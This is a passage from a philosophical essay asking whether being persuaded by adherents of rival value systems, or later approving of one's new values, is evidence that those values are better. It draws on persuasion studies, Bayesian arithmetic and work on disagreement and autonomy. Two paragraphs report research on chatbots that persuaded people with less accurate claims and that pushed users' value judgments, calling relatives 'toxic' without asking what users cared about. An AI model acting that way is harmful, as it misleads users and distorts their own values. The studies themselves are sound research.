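Even so, living among adherents converts fewer people than one might fear. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, a new religious movement widely accused of brainwashing recruits. She followed more than 1,000 people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within two years.

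These guests had agreed to come, so they were probably more receptive than a random sample of Londoners. If the church had an irresistible technique, it should have worked on more of them. But Barker counted members, and membership is an imperfect sign of what people value. Someone could decline to join and still go home more religious, or stay mainly because their friends were there. Her figures make it unlikely that a month with the Stoics would make Ana a lifelong Stoic, but they don't show whether she would come to value health and comfort a little less.

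### Persuasion by chatbots

Some of the largest recent studies of persuasion use AI systems to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models became more persuasive when they were given additional training in persuasion or told to pack in information. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate.

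The participants gave opinions on political questions, so this is again not a study of ends, but it does matter for how Ana should treat an impressive speaker. An adherent who answers every question with six facts may be persuasive because of the number of facts, and she will not have time to check them all during the visit. She could ask which two matter most and look those up.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined what happens when people bring their own problems to a chatbot. They used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a person's beliefs about reality, their value judgments or their actions. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work.

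Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe potential for distorted value judgments was rarer still. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of these, the chatbot called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about it without asking what the user cared about. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such problems than to other conversations.

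Sharma and colleagues count a value judgment as distorted when it is not authentic to the person's own values, meaning the deep principles that guide the person across many situations. In their example, a chatbot pressures someone who believes that a forest matters into thinking that economic needs should come first, without the person realizing it. They do not count changing one's behaviour or deferring to somebody else as a problem in itself. By this standard, Ana could ask the Stoic for advice and take it without her judgment being distorted, provided that it still expressed what she cares about. In the conversations themselves, the researchers looked for users handing moral judgments over to the chatbot as the sign of distortion.

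This works well for someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a husband and never considers what they want from a marriage. It works less well when someone's deep principles change. If the defender of tradition convinces Ana to put her parents first, her new judgments will be authentic to her new principles but not to her old ones. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves. That would rule out simply taking them from an adherent, but it leaves open how much help is too much. They worked from single conversations and mostly measured the potential for harm, so we can't tell from their rates how many users ended up with different values.

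### Opinions, judgments and lasting values

The studies differ a good deal in what could change and in how long anybody kept watching.

| Study | What could change | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed answers in a park | Stated moral opinions | Same session |
| Reversed answers on a tablet | Opinions about policy | About a week later |
| Order of trolley cases | Judgments about cases, and one principle | Same session |
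| Counterarguments in a scanner | Political and other beliefs | About seven weeks later |
| Class on eating meat | A moral opinion and food purchases | After the class |
| Conversations with canvassers | Attitudes towards a group | Three months later |
| ChangeMyView | A view on one question, and the values people expressed | Same discussion |
| Church workshops | Membership | Two years later |
| Survey of Australians | Ratings of values | Two years later |

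Only the last of these studies measured people's values over a long period, and nobody in it was trying to persuade them. The best-controlled experiments mostly tested opinions and single judgments. No study in the table gave people several weeks with an able adherent, let alone with five who disagreed, so we can't use them to estimate how likely Ana would be to convert.

An able adherent could probably change what Ana says about a particular case by the end of an evening. Getting her to care about something new a year later would be much harder, and would probably require her to live differently in the meantime. If an adherent does succeed quickly, he most likely appealed to something she already cared about or attacked a value she had never thought about.

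Researchers could test this more directly. They could ask several hundred volunteers what they value for its own sake, record how much they give to charity, and randomly assign each of them to spend three weeks with a hedonist, a Stoic, an egoist or, as a control, a cooking teacher. A year later they could repeat the questions, check the donations again, and see whether the volunteers remembered their original answers.

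## What being persuaded is evidence of

Suppose the Stoic was honest with Ana, left out nothing important, and persuaded her. The more often someone with a mistaken value system would have persuaded her just as easily, the less this should increase her confidence in Stoicism.

To put numbers on this, assume that moral realism is true and that exactly one of the five systems is correct. Before the visits, Ana gives each system a probability of 0.2. Let

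p = the chance that an adherent persuades her if his system is correct

q = the chance that an adherent persuades her if his system is not correct

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(Stoicism is correct | the Stoic persuades her) = 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8q)

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, being persuaded once raises Ana's credence in Stoicism from 0.20 to 0.27, but if q is 0.1, it raises her credence to 0.69. She might feel equally convinced in both cases, because they differ only in how likely Stoics would have been to persuade her if they were mistaken.

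All five adherents persuaded Ana. If Stoicism is correct, the chance of this was p × q⁴, since one correct adherent and four mistaken ones all had to succeed. The chance was the same if any of the other four systems is correct, so each system stays at 0.20. Ana has learned only that people persuade her easily, because for any given p, five successes out of five are 1,296 times as likely if q is 0.6 as if q is 0.1.

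She would have learned more if one of the five had failed to persuade her. If only the egoist had failed, then with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the probability of egoism would have dropped from 0.20 to 0.04, and the probability of each of the others would have risen to 0.24.

The example leaves out the possibility that none of the five systems is correct, and the five successes count slightly against it. Suppose Ana began with a probability of 0.5 that none is correct and 0.1 for each system. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the visits would lower the probability that none is correct to 0.40 and raise the probability of each system to 0.12. She would have a little more reason to leave her old values, but no idea which system to adopt.

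The example also assumes that the adherents are equally persuasive and that one visit does not affect the next. The second assumption is doubtful, since what Ana accepts from one adherent affects how she hears another. The first is easier to relax. Suppose the Stoic is a poor speaker, so that p is 0.6 and q is 0.2 for him, but 0.9 and 0.6 for the other four. If all five persuade her, Stoicism ends with a probability of 0.33 and each of the others with 0.17. She should give more weight to being persuaded by a poor speaker, provided that he would have done much worse with a mistaken system.

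Ana's own interests also affect q. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, discusses Peter Singer and Peter Unger's claim that people should give almost all their money to famine relief. He says that even if the claim is true, it is unsurprising that nearly everyone rejects it, because accepting it would mean either giving up most of what they own or thinking very badly of themselves. The egoist tells Ana that she may keep her money, which she would like to believe, so q is probably higher for him than for the adherent who puts suffering first.

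### Why Ana cannot look up p and q

Researchers measure a medical test's reliability by trying it on patients whose condition they already know from another method, such as a biopsy. To measure q this way, Ana would need a set of value systems she already knew were mistaken. Physicists who disagree about a theory typically agree on which experimental results would settle it. Enoch accepts that people in moral disputes have no such agreed method. He doesn't think this refutes realism, because there can be a truth even if nobody agrees on how to find it. But it leaves Ana without known cases to test herself against.

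She could test herself on easy cases. If she read the ablest historical defences of slavery and agreed with them, she would have good reason to think q was high. But she would be using her own moral judgment to decide which answers were right. Her resistance to slavery's defenders may also be weak evidence of her resistance to Stoics, since people have told her since childhood that slavery is wrong but nobody has warned her about Stoicism. The experiments on persuasion don't help here, because they recorded whether people changed their answers, not whether the new answers were right.

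We can roughly estimate q, the chance that a mistaken system persuades her, without knowing which systems are mistaken, because at least four of the five that persuaded her must be wrong somewhere. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of another success, after s successes in n trials, as (s + 1) / (n + 2). Counting four mistaken systems that all persuaded her as four successes in four trials gives q = 5/6, or about 0.83. Even if a correct system were certain to persuade her, being persuaded by a system would then raise the probability that it is correct only from 0.20 to 0.23.

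### What the adherents' conviction adds

Each adherent has thought about his system for years and is sure it is correct. Perhaps Ana should treat this as evidence in itself, even when she cannot follow his arguments.

Conciliationism is the view that when people disagree with someone they regard as equally reliable, they should move towards that person's opinion. David Christensen is a prominent defender of this view, and Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for a strong version that he calls the equal weight view. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a horse race. You are confident that horse A won, and your friend is just as confident that horse B won. Elga holds that you should now give each verdict a 50% chance of being right. If you instead stayed 70% confident in your own verdict whenever you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements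 you would conclude that you had been right about seventy times and were clearly the better judge. Elga finds it absurd that you could conclude this without ever learning the result of a race.

His general rule is

P_new(I am right) = P_prior(I would be right | the circumstances of the disagreement)

where P_prior sets aside what both people think about the disputed question and their reasoning about it. The circumstances can favour one side. In an example Elga takes from Christensen, two friends work out what they owe for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first can stay confident, because absurd answers usually come from a slip.

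Suppose Ana regards her five adherents as equally reliable. Each is 90% sure of his own system and gives 2.5% to each of the other four. If she simply averages their opinions, each system gets

(0.9 + 4 × 0.025) / 5 = 0.2

and she is back where she started. Elga does not recommend averaging in every case, but no rule that treats the five alike could favour one of them.

Their disagreement with Ana's original values is more threatening. If she has to give the same weight to every thoughtful person who rejects equal concern for strangers, she can hardly stay confident in it. Elga replies that people rarely count their moral opponents as equally reliable. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about related questions such as whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of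 these related questions, so even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it too.

One could object that Ann is not entitled to assume she is right about the related questions, and that she should treat the whole cluster as one dispute in which Beth's opinion deserves as much weight as her own. According to Elga, once Ann sets aside so much of her moral outlook, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is, so the equal weight view gives no definite verdict.

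This may work for Ann, whose outlook is stable, but Ana's changed. By the end of the Stoic's visit she also agreed with him about the related questions, so she would have counted him as a reliable judge and her earlier self as a poor one. Elga holds that people who undergo a sudden conversion should heavily discount their earlier views, because they now believe their old selves were wrong about so much. A few weeks later, under the hedonist's influence, Ana would have discounted her Stoic views for the same reason.

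Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that disagreement undermines much of what people take to be moral knowledge. She called a belief controversial if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than that you are. She argued that controversial beliefs are not knowledge, and that many moral beliefs are controversial. The Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* explains that she treats other people as equals on moral questions because we have no independent way to identify moral experts. We can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but we have no comparable way to check a Stoic's moral judgments.

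The Prindle Institute also reports a reply from the philosopher Sherman, who thinks we can sometimes identify people we should not regard as equals. We know from other subjects what bias looks like, and we can recognize it in moral reasoning. A landlord who denies that tenants have any rights is an obvious candidate. This doesn't help Ana much, because her adherents are thoughtful and none of them had anything to gain. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that McGrath does not adequately support her key premise and that there is good reason to think it false.

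Enoch (2010), in *Not Just a Truthometer*, argues that people cannot and should not treat themselves as mere devices with some probability of tracking the truth. He rejects the picture behind the equal weight view, in which two people who disagree are like two thermometers showing different temperatures, which a visitor who knows nothing else about them should trust equally. Ana has to judge the egoist's reliability from her own point of view, and part of her evidence is how often he gets things right as far as she can tell. If she has good reason to believe that a stranger's pain matters, his denial is some evidence that he is a worse judge than she thought. Her reason for trusting him less is that the stranger's pain matters, not that she believes it does.

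Elga's horse race makes it look too easy to discount someone's judgment, since the egoist can discount Ana's in the same way. Enoch accepts that people should often become less confident when they disagree, but thinks little can be said in general about how much, because that depends on how well justified their other beliefs are. That seems right for Ana's firmest convictions. If an adherent told her to walk past an injured child, she would have much better reason to doubt his judgment than her own. Enoch's view is less helpful on whether her mother counts for more than a stranger, because she no longer has a settled judgment about that from which to doubt anyone else's.

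Conciliationism also faces a problem when applied to itself. Many able philosophers reject it, and *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) acknowledges that most of the attention it has received is negative. Conciliationists who follow their own advice should therefore become less confident in it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), Elga concludes that a fully conciliatory view is incoherent. He prefers a partly conciliatory one, on which people should give ground on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement.

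Enoch thinks disagreement by itself has almost no force against realism, the view that there is something for value systems to be correct about, because disagreement has many other explanations. Moral questions are hard, people reason badly, and their interests distort their views. If two careful people do the same sum and get different answers, we conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, even if we can't find it. A realist may draw the same conclusion about the egoist and the Stoic. This won't convince someone who already doubts realism, and it gives little practical help to a realist who can't tell which of the two is mistaken.

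### Why a million adherents are not a million witnesses

The Stoic might point out that others share his view. If a million people do, that sounds like much better evidence than one man's opinion.

The number of people who hold a view would be good evidence for it if they had reached it independently. Suppose 99 people each answer a yes-or-no question independently, with a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. Elga accepts that people should let such a majority overrule their own judgment if they regard its members as equally reliable and independent. But copied answers add no evidence. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. If one of the 99 people answers and the other 98 copy, the group still has only a 60% chance of being right.

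A million Stoics who learned Stoicism from the same book are mostly copies in this sense, but they may still add some evidence if each of them examined the book's claims and could have rejected them. Suppose a reader has a 95% chance of staying a Stoic if Stoicism is correct and a 90% chance if it is not. One reader who stays is very weak evidence, multiplying the odds in favour of Stoicism by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A hundred readers who all stay for independent reasons would multiply the odds by about 220. But if they all stay because their friends are Stoics, or because they learned from the book to dismiss objections in the same way, the hundredth reader adds almost no evidence.

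Ana's own values raise the same problem. Steven Pinker, who argues that morality requires impartiality, has suggested that Judaism, Christianity, Hinduism, Buddhism, Confucianism, Islam and other traditions independently discovered versions of the Golden Rule. New Ideal's *Skeptics of Religion Should Question Their Moral Theology* replies that Judaism influenced Christianity and Islam, and that Hinduism influenced Buddhism, so no social scientist would count them as separate data. The article adds that ancient Greek ethics centred on a person's own flourishing and contained no such principle. New Ideal belongs to the Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes egoism, but its point about influence is sound. There were fewer independent discoveries than Pinker's list suggests, though probably more than one, because Confucius is unlikely to have taken the idea from Judaism.

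When Ana hears that a value system has many adherents, she should ask how many of them converted from another system, and what might have made them leave. A hundred former egoists who became Stoics in different countries, after reading different books, would be better evidence for Stoicism than a million people who were raised as Stoics.

### Taking someone's word for it

Ana believes that a drug works because her doctor says so, and nobody thinks less of her for it. Many philosophers think that believing an act is wrong because someone says so is different. In an example from Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realizes that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it because the friend is usually reliable.

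Hills allows that Eleanor might come to know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong, so she can't explain it or work out what follows for new cases. If Ana believes the Stoic when he says that anger at a rude shop assistant is always a mistake, she won't know what to think about anger at a man who beats his dog. Hills thinks that acting well requires this understanding as well as doing the right thing.

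Others think moral testimony is no different from other testimony. Paulina Sliwa defends it partly by pointing out that people often ask for moral advice without seeming to do anything wrong. Someone going through a divorce may know that anger is clouding their judgment and ask a fair-minded friend what they owe their spouse. It would be a little vain to refuse to trust the friend because one ought to find the answer oneself.

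The friend in this example helps the person in the divorce apply values they share. That person can also point to many occasions when the friend judged fairly by standards they both accept. Ana has no such record for the Stoic on the question that divides them. If moral testimony about ultimate values seems odd, that may be partly because it is hard to tell whose word to trust. It is even harder for Ana because she got the Stoic by a random draw and did not choose him for his wisdom.

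For now, she could reasonably take his word as a reason to look harder at an argument she was about to dismiss, but it is a poor reason to reorganize what she cares about.

### The accident of Ana's upbringing

So far Ana's original values have had an advantage, because she has been asking whether the visits give her enough reason to abandon those values. But she got them from her mother, and she chose neither her mother nor the Stoic. An identical twin raised by the family of the defender of tradition would probably put family first and feel just as sure about it.

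Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, describes a worry of this kind that the political philosopher G. A. Cohen had about his education. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. So he seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think the distinction sound.

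Cohen extended the worry to religious and political beliefs. He argued, roughly, that people who hold a belief because of their upbringing usually have no better grounds for it than people raised differently have for a rival belief, and that it is irrational to prefer one belief to another without better grounds. Boot argues in *Paradoxes of Conviction* that this is a fallacy. If it isn't, a great many people are irrational about the things that matter most to them.

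This is the strongest argument for Ana to change. Her mother was the first adherent in the earlier example. A child of five believes nearly anything a loving parent says, so p and q were both close to 1, and her mother's success in persuading her is almost no evidence that equal concern is right. Suppose Ana starts by giving equal concern and the five other systems a probability of 1/6 each, with p = 1 and q = 1 for her mother's lessons and p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 for each of the five visits. After all six succeed in persuading her, equal concern drops from 0.17 to 0.12 and each of the others rises to 0.18, because she learned equal concern when she was least able to judge it.

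She could fairly object that she has done more than listen to her mother. She has lived by equal concern for years and had plenty of chances to find problems with it. If mistaken values tend to cause trouble that people notice, her experience should be some evidence for equal concern.

Philosophers disagree about why such origins are worrying. Roger White argues that the worry is about disagreement, and that the accident only draws attention to it. In his version of the story, Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, and explains this by the disagreement there would have been. Andreas Mogensen similarly argues that disagreement can matter even when the people who would have disagreed are missing for arbitrary reasons. If a flood had wiped out every village that put family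 first, the survivors' agreement would not make equal concern any more likely to be correct.

Vavova thinks White and Mogensen have found a correlation, not the cause. If a dictator brainwashed everybody into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but there would still be reason to doubt the belief. On her view, both disagreement and an unflattering origin matter when they are evidence of error.

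She illustrates this with an invented experiment. You watch a video, read some data about pet therapy, and conclude that your grandmother needs a puppy. Then the researchers tell you that half of the participants saw a version of the video with hidden cues that made them misread the data, and that they can't tell which version you saw. This should make you less confident. You couldn't defend your confidence by replying that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky enough to see the video without the cues. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a reply much like this about moral beliefs. He thought that if people have good reasons for a conviction, they can count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it.

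Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on their arguments for it. She contrasts this with a stricter principle that requires people to revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. The stricter principle would lead to a very general scepticism, because people who set aside everything they believe have no way to show that they are reliable.

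This explains why a contingent origin is not by itself evidence of error. Ana's upbringing could always have misled her, just as she could always be dreaming, but she needs a reason to think it likely. Suppose the twin's parents were as kind, honest and well informed as Ana's mother, and encouraged just as many questions. Then two equally good upbringings produced opposite convictions. At least one of the twins is mistaken, and Ana has no independent reason to think it is the other one, so by Vavova's principle she should become less confident. If the twin's parents instead punished her for asking questions, Ana can reasonably think that her own upbringing was less likely to mislead.

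The principle gives less guidance on values on which almost everything else rests. Vavova imagines a thinker whose beliefs form an upside-down pyramid, with a single belief at the bottom. To assess that belief independently, this person would have to set aside all the others, leaving no basis for assessing anything. Vavova's principle therefore does not require the thinker to revise that belief. Similarly, if Ana sets aside the idea that other people matter, she may have no way to judge which upbringings are good. That protects her deepest value from this particular argument, but it would also protect a committed egoist's.

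Brian Tomasik goes further in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He accepts that his moral views depend on his genes and experiences, and that different ones would have given him different views. But without any genes or experiences, he says, there would be no "you" to choose values at all, so the arbitrariness of those values is not necessarily a bias that people should try to remove. He compares this to enjoying chocolate, which people can keep doing after they learn how the brain produces the pleasure and that a different brain might have preferred elephant dung.

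Tomasik is right that Ana has to use some of her values to judge the others. It doesn't follow that she should keep the ones she has, since she can use her concern for honesty to criticize a family habit that depends on pretending. His comparison also depends on there being no moral truth. A realist could answer that needing eyes to see is no reason to trust eyes that blur everything more than a yard away.

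Even if Tomasik is wrong, the argument from upbringing has another limit. It lowers Ana's confidence in her old values without giving her any reason to trust the new ones. The five adherents had upbringings too, and she met them through a random draw. If such accidents disqualify what her mother taught her, they also disqualify most of what the Stoic taught her.

### If there is no moral truth to track

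If there are no moral truths, p and q no longer measure anything, because no system is correct in the sense the example assumed. The case for giving weight to other people's convictions also weakens. Elga presents his view as one about factual claims, and invites readers who think moral claims are not factual to substitute a political claim that is. Ana might still compromise with the egoist for the sake of peace, but that gives her no reason to agree with him. The worry about upbringing changes too. Vavova says Cohen's discovery is evidence of error if there is a fact of the matter about the distinction. If there is no fact about whether family comes first, Ana and her twin just care about different things.

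Some of what Ana learned does not depend on moral truth. The egoist may have shown her that her charity wastes half its money. She may also have learned how some of her judgments are connected. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion as an example. Thomson imagines a man in hospital who finds himself plugged into a famous violinist, and the violinist will die if the man unplugs himself. Someone with no clear opinion about the case may still accept that if the man may unplug himself, then abortion is permissible even if the fetus has full moral status. This person has learned how the two questions are related without answering either. Similarly, the hedonist might convince Ana that if secret infidelity harms nobody, then broken promises to the dead harm nobody either. She would still have to decide whether to accept both claims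 or neither.

An idealizing subjectivist can still use the arithmetic if "correct" means that Ana would hold the system after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. Then p and q measure how well being persuaded now predicts what she would value under those conditions. The constructivist can do the same by taking "correct" to mean that the system follows from Ana's commitments. But we could no longer assume that exactly one of the five systems is correct, since Ana might end up with a mixture, or with different values depending on the order in which she thinks things through.

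On this reading, she can start to measure her own reliability. Suppose her old diaries record ten moral views that somebody talked her into during her twenties. She has since learned more about all ten subjects, and she still holds two of the views. Her record would suggest that about one in five of her conversions survives further reflection, however certain she felt at the time. The estimate is crude, partly because she may have kept those two views only by avoiding anyone who would argue with her about them.

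## Whether approving of one's new values shows they are better

Ana would need years of old diaries to check her record of being persuaded. A quicker check is to ask herself whether she approves of her new values after considering them and how she came by them. Suppose the Stoics did convert her, and a year later she is glad of it. She remembers how much she used to worry about her health, and she wouldn't go back. Many people would take this as a sign that she had changed for the better, and some philosophers have made this kind of approval central to their theories.

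### Wanting to have a desire

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. Callard gives an example on Minds Almost Meeting: she wants to stay up late but wishes she didn't want to. Her wish is a second-order desire because it is about another desire. If someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

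Frankfurt illustrates the idea with drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he gives in, he acts against a desire that he has made his own. An addict with no second-order volitions, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

By this standard, Ana's Stoic calm is her own, because she has it and wants it to guide her. But Frankfurt was explaining free will, and he noted that second-order volitions need not express a moral view. We could use his account to test whether Ana's values have improved only if we showed that her higher-order desires reliably favor the better of her other desires.

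But she could have picked up those desires in the same way. If she wants to be calm because her housemates admired calm people, perhaps she should check whether she approves of wanting to be calm. This would take a third-order desire, which would need checking in turn, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered such worries by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments", and later to satisfaction, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan also says that Frankfurt added wholeheartedness to his theory to stop the appeals to ever higher desires.

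Satisfaction stops the regress because it isn't another desire that needs approval. But people can lack restlessness because they are exhausted or because nobody around them disagrees, and a thorough conversion would leave Ana with no restlessness.

It is also unclear why a higher-order desire should have more authority than the desire it is about. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery out of friendship, even though growing up in a slaveholding town has led him to believe that this is wrong. Huck wishes he were the sort of boy who would turn Jim in, but this higher-order desire is worse than the sympathy he wishes he didn't feel.

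The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Frankfurt with Gary Watson, who gives the authority to a person's judgment of what makes sense given their values, and Michael Bratman, who gives it to their policies. Neither view would help with Huck, whose values and policies also came from the town. *Disputing Autonomy* separates "structural" answers to the regress, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, from "procedural" ones, such as Gerald Dworkin's and John Christman's. Roughly, structural answers depend on how a person's attitudes fit together now, while procedural ones also depend on how the person formed or examined them.

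### Korsgaard and the Mafioso

Korsgaard (1992) gives endorsement a larger role in the lectures that became *The Sources of Normativity*. When people notice a desire, they can step back and ask whether it is really a reason to act. On her view, a reason is a desire or other impulse that survives this scrutiny, so the scrutiny doesn't have to match any further fact.

She traces the method to Hume, who thought we should ask whether moral feelings are good for us to have, since there is no separate truth for them to match. As she reads him, people who consult their own interests find that being moral is good for them, and people who consult their moral feelings approve of having them. If people approve of morality from both standpoints, and there is no other standpoint to object from, they have no reason to reject it.

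Korsgaard thinks this leaves a gap. She imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could hide it, though she would hate herself if she did. But she has read Hume, and believes she has this feeling only because such acts usually damage the system of justice. In this case, hiding the will would damage nothing and might save lives. She approves of moral feelings in general, but that doesn't settle whether she should obey this one. If she decides to do whatever is most useful, she can ask why usefulness is a reason, and she is back in a regress.

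Korsgaard argues that identities such as friend or citizen give people their reasons, and that these identities depend on their humanity, which they must value in everyone.

G. A. Cohen replied with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When he feels an urge to spare someone, he steps back, reflects, and decides that mercy would be unworthy of him, so he seems to pass the test.

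In his essay *Willing the Law*, David Velleman discusses Korsgaard's view of a Mafioso's obligations to the mob. She holds that in a sense he really is bound by his code until he gives it up, because "it is the endorsement that does the normative work". To say that his obligations only seem real to him would be, she says, an "easy way out". But she also argues that if he asked why his code mattered, he would find that its importance depended on the value of his own humanity, and then that he had to value everyone's, so he would have to leave the mob.

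Velleman thinks this concedes more than Kantians usually do. The Mafioso's reasons at the moment he pulls the trigger may favour shooting. He is irrational because he also has reasons to become a different person, which takes time. *Deep Reflection*, a defence of Korsgaard, argues that Velleman reads his own account of agency into hers and that she need not make that concession.

Cohen also objected that a law people make for themselves hardly binds them if they can repeal it whenever they like. Korsgaard answered that they need a reason to repeal it. Velleman replies that if endorsing something makes it a reason, reasons are too easy to find. He describes someone who lets himself overeat because it is Tuesday. He can't use that excuse on other days, but he still found it with very little effort.

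So Korsgaard can rule out the Mafioso's values only if her argument from humanity works. Otherwise, his approval of himself counts for as much as anyone else's. If the argument works, it shows that he is making a mistake he could discover by thinking further, even if he never stops approving of himself.

Even if the argument works, Ana still has a lot to decide, since decent people can be Stoics or hedonists. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, argues that Korsgaard cannot explain how to choose among the identities that morality permits. Endorsing one is redundant if there are already reasons to prefer it, and arbitrary if there are none. In the second case, people's choices depend on whatever circumstances formed their preferences. O'Shea prefers to say that people do not make the laws of these identities but can make them their own. On that account, Ana takes up Stoicism by endorsing it after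 finding good reasons for it, and her endorsement is not one of those reasons.

### Thirty conversions

Ana's situation is worse than the Mafioso's in one respect, because the Stoics may have changed the values she uses to judge what they did. Carlsmith considers the idea that the right way to idealize someone is whichever way they would choose after going through it. He objects that this kind of approval, which he calls self-ratification, is too easy to produce. If someone could brainwash Ana into caring only about paperclips, they could probably also make her remember the brainwashing as a moment of insight. Her new values would give her a reason to approve of it too, since she would want as many paperclips as possible and the brainwashing created another person who would make them.

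Carlsmith compares treating approval of one's new values as evidence that they are better to defining the best voting procedure as the one that would win a vote held under the best voting procedure. Many procedures could pass this test. For example, if one man decides everything in a country, including how decisions are made, he may well vote to keep that arrangement.

Ana has six value systems to consider, her own and the five she heard. From each, a person could convert to any of the other five, so the number of possible one-way conversions is

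6 × 5 = 30

Suppose everyone who converts to a value system later approves of having done so. Then all 30 conversions pass the test of later approval. They form 15 pairs, each a conversion and its reverse. Ana would be glad to have gone from equal concern to egoism, and just as glad to have gone the other way. At most one change in each pair can be an improvement, so the test is wrong about at least 15 of the 30. Ana could even go from equal concern to egoism, then to Stoicism, then back to equal concern, and approve of every step.

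Her reasons for approving wouldn't add much, given how readily people defend answers they never gave.

Converts don't always approve of their conversion. Ana might become an egoist and find that her friends stop inviting her to things, which would make converting a mistake by an egoist's own standards. Or a preacher might persuade her to value honesty, and she might then discover that he had lied to her. She could keep the value and still object to how she got it.

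This makes regret more informative than approval. Suppose 98% of people approve afterwards of a change for the better, and 95% approve of a change for the worse. If Ana starts out thinking that her change is equally likely to be either, then

P(better | she approves) = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

P(better | she does not approve) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) ≈ 0.29

Her approval tells her almost nothing, but if she has doubts about Stoicism after a year as a Stoic, she should take them seriously.

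### Stricter tests

A better test would rule out brainwashing without ruling out reform. Suppose Walter, a landlord, refuses to rent to immigrants. He breaks his hip, and his neighbor Samira, a Syrian immigrant, brings him supper for six weeks. He grows fond of her, becomes embarrassed by things he used to say, and within months is renting to anyone who can pay. Most people would call this an improvement.

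We could require that people approve of a change in their values before it happens. This would rule out conversion by the egoist novel, since the altruist who picks it up doesn't want to become an egoist. It would also rule out most of the 30 conversions. Perhaps Ana would agree in advance to let the hedonist refine her idea of welfare, an egoist would agree to become a Stoic for the peace of mind, and a hedonist would agree to put agony first. Then 3 of the 30 would pass, and none of them would reverse another.

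But Walter fails this test too. If someone had told him in October that he would have Syrian tenants by spring and be happy about it, he would have tried to prevent it. One could reply that he would have agreed to something more general, such as changing his mind if he turned out to be wrong about people. This reply helps if his prejudice rested on false beliefs, but not if he simply despised foreigners. Carlsmith adds that such a test leaves no room to criticize people's present preferences about how to change. Some people would willingly agree in advance to a process that ruined their judgment.

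Requiring people to approve of a change both before and after it happens rules out changes that they seek and then regret. A recruit may want a soldier's hardness, acquire it, and hate what it does to him. But this test also blocks every change that requiring only prior approval would block, along with some painful improvements. A woman who resolves to be honest with herself may succeed and then wish she had stayed comfortable.

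Changing values in small steps causes another problem. Ana might agree to become a hedonist, and then, as a hedonist, agree to make reducing agony her first priority, although she would have refused to make that change directly. If only her most recent self has to approve, a long enough series of steps could lead her to almost any values. But if her original self has to approve every step, her values will always be limited by the judgment of a younger self who knew less.

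One test is whether people still approve of their new values after learning how the change came about. Christman's account of autonomy includes roughly this condition, which excludes changes that depend on concealment. Korsgaard gives the example of Bernard Mandeville's ironic suggestion that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. She thinks anyone who believed this would stop feeling bound by virtue.

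Cult members who are grateful for their conversion can pass this test. Someone whose values have improved can also fail it, as Walter might if he found out that his daughter had asked Samira to befriend him in the hope of changing his mind. He might feel like a fool and go back to his old rules out of spite. Similarly, the lawyer might decide against an honest act if she learned where her scruple came from.

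**Requiring stability when the arguments come in a different order** excludes a conversion that happened only because Ana heard the hedonist before the Stoic. But some lessons have to come in order, as algebra comes before calculus. If Samira had begun with a leaflet about prejudice, Walter would have shut the door, and there would have been no suppers. And a value system that trapped everyone who encountered it, whatever the order of the arguments, would be stable but might still be terrible.

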